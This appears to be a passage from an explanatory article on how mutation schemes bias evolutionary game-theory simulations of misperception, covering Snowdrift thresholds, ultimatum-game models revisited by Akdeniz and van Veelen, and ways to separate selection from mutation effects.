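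In the Snowdrift game where the payoff for shovelling together is 3, the population gathers around a trait of 0.5, which is also the average for a trait not under selection. Salahshour and Couzin can rule out coincidence because they varied this payoff and found that the population gathers at the threshold for unconditional cooperation wherever it is. When the payoff is 4, for example, the threshold is 0.25.

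Mutation makes some of Salahshour's findings about optimism harder to interpret. In one variant of the game with social information, agents know the true cost of contributing but inherit a perceived benefit between 0 and 2. They come to overestimate the benefit. But the true benefit is at most 1 in this dilemma and new values average 1, so mutation pushes perceptions towards optimism even without selection. In another variant, agents know the benefit and inherit a perceived cost between 0 and 2. When few agents contribute, the average perceived cost is close to the true cost of 1, which is also the middle of the range. As cooperation spreads, the average falls below 1, which even mutation over the whole range would not produce by itself.

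In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) found a similar problem in two well-known models. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People in experiments often reject low offers, as if rejecting had some value of its own. In a 2013 model by Rand and colleagues, each of 100 agents inherits an offer and the lowest offer it will accept, both as a share of the money. Selection always favours accepting less, but mutation draws both numbers uniformly at random from 0 to 1.

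If an agent's lowest acceptable offer is 0.1, such a mutation raises it by 0.4 on average. As selection weakens, the population's averages rise from near 0 towards 0.5. A modeller can therefore match any average in between by adjusting the strength of selection.

Akdeniz and van Veelen reran the model with mutation rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and with mutations that change a number by at most 0.1 in either direction. Average offers and lowest acceptable offers stayed low over a wider range of selection strengths, and reached the levels seen in experiments only under weaker selection.

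The new version also showed that selection can favour proposers who offer a little more than most responders require, because recurrent mutation keeps producing responders who reject low offers. Rejecting 1 euro out of 10 loses the responder only 1 euro, but a proposer who offers 1 euro when the responder would have accepted 2 loses 8. Suppose 5 per cent of responders are mutants who reject anything below 2 per cent of the money. Out of 100 euros, a proposer who offers nothing earns 95 on average, and one who offers 2 earns 98. Under strong selection, the extra amount offered was easiest to see at the highest mutation rate and barely visible with mutations over the whole range.

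Mutation still doesn't explain why people reject low offers. In all the models where rejecting has no benefit, the most common type accepts anything, and types that demand more are progressively rarer. The experiments don't show this pattern, so Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that an explanation must include some way that rejection increases fitness. One possibility is that proposers find out who accepts low offers and offer those people less. Turning down money would then be a commitment, as in the models of visible misperception.

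### Telling the explanations apart

Changing the mutation process can show which explanation applies to a misperception. The table gives the expected results in a large population that has stabilised.

| Misperception | If mutation becomes ten times rarer | If mutation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured by selection | It stays common | It stays common |
| Harmless | Fewer variants exist at once | Variants disappear by chance until one is left |
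| Harmful but recurrent | Its share falls to about a tenth | It disappears |

In the earlier example, misperceivers lose 1 per cent of their fitness and make up 10 per cent of the population. If mutation stopped, their share would fall to 1 per cent in about 240 generations. Harmless variants would last much longer. In a population of 10,000 agents, chance would take about 20,000 generations to eliminate all but one of them.

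Local mutations help reveal a bias, but they don't remove it completely. A trait at 0 can't go lower, so a step of up to 0.1 in either direction raises it by 0.025 on average. If a neutral trait starts at 0 and mutates at a rate of 0.001, its average after 1,000 generations is about 0.02 with local mutations, compared with 0.32 when mutation draws from the whole range. In the long run both averages approach 0.5. Starting from many different values, as Kaznatcheev and colleagues did in their network simulation, also helps reveal a bias.

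A more direct comparison is to give every agent a second trait that starts at the same value and mutates in the same way but affects nothing. Any consistent difference between the two traits is then due to selection. This requires many runs, since in a single run one value of the neutral trait may become common just because a successful agent happened to carry it.

The kind of mutation can matter even when the rate stays the same. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports simulations of repeated games in which strategies can base their choices on previous rounds. The researchers varied how strongly mutation favoured extreme values. Without this bias, many games remained unresolved. A moderate bias worked well for both classes of strategy they tested, but allowing only extreme values worked for only one class.

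Stopping mutation in a finite population may end a cycle in which selection regularly favours the misperception. For example, conditional cooperators could die out while rare, although they would have spread again once defectors became common. When a population cycles like this, it is more informative to add a few misperceivers at different points in the cycle and check whether they have more offspring than the rest of the population.
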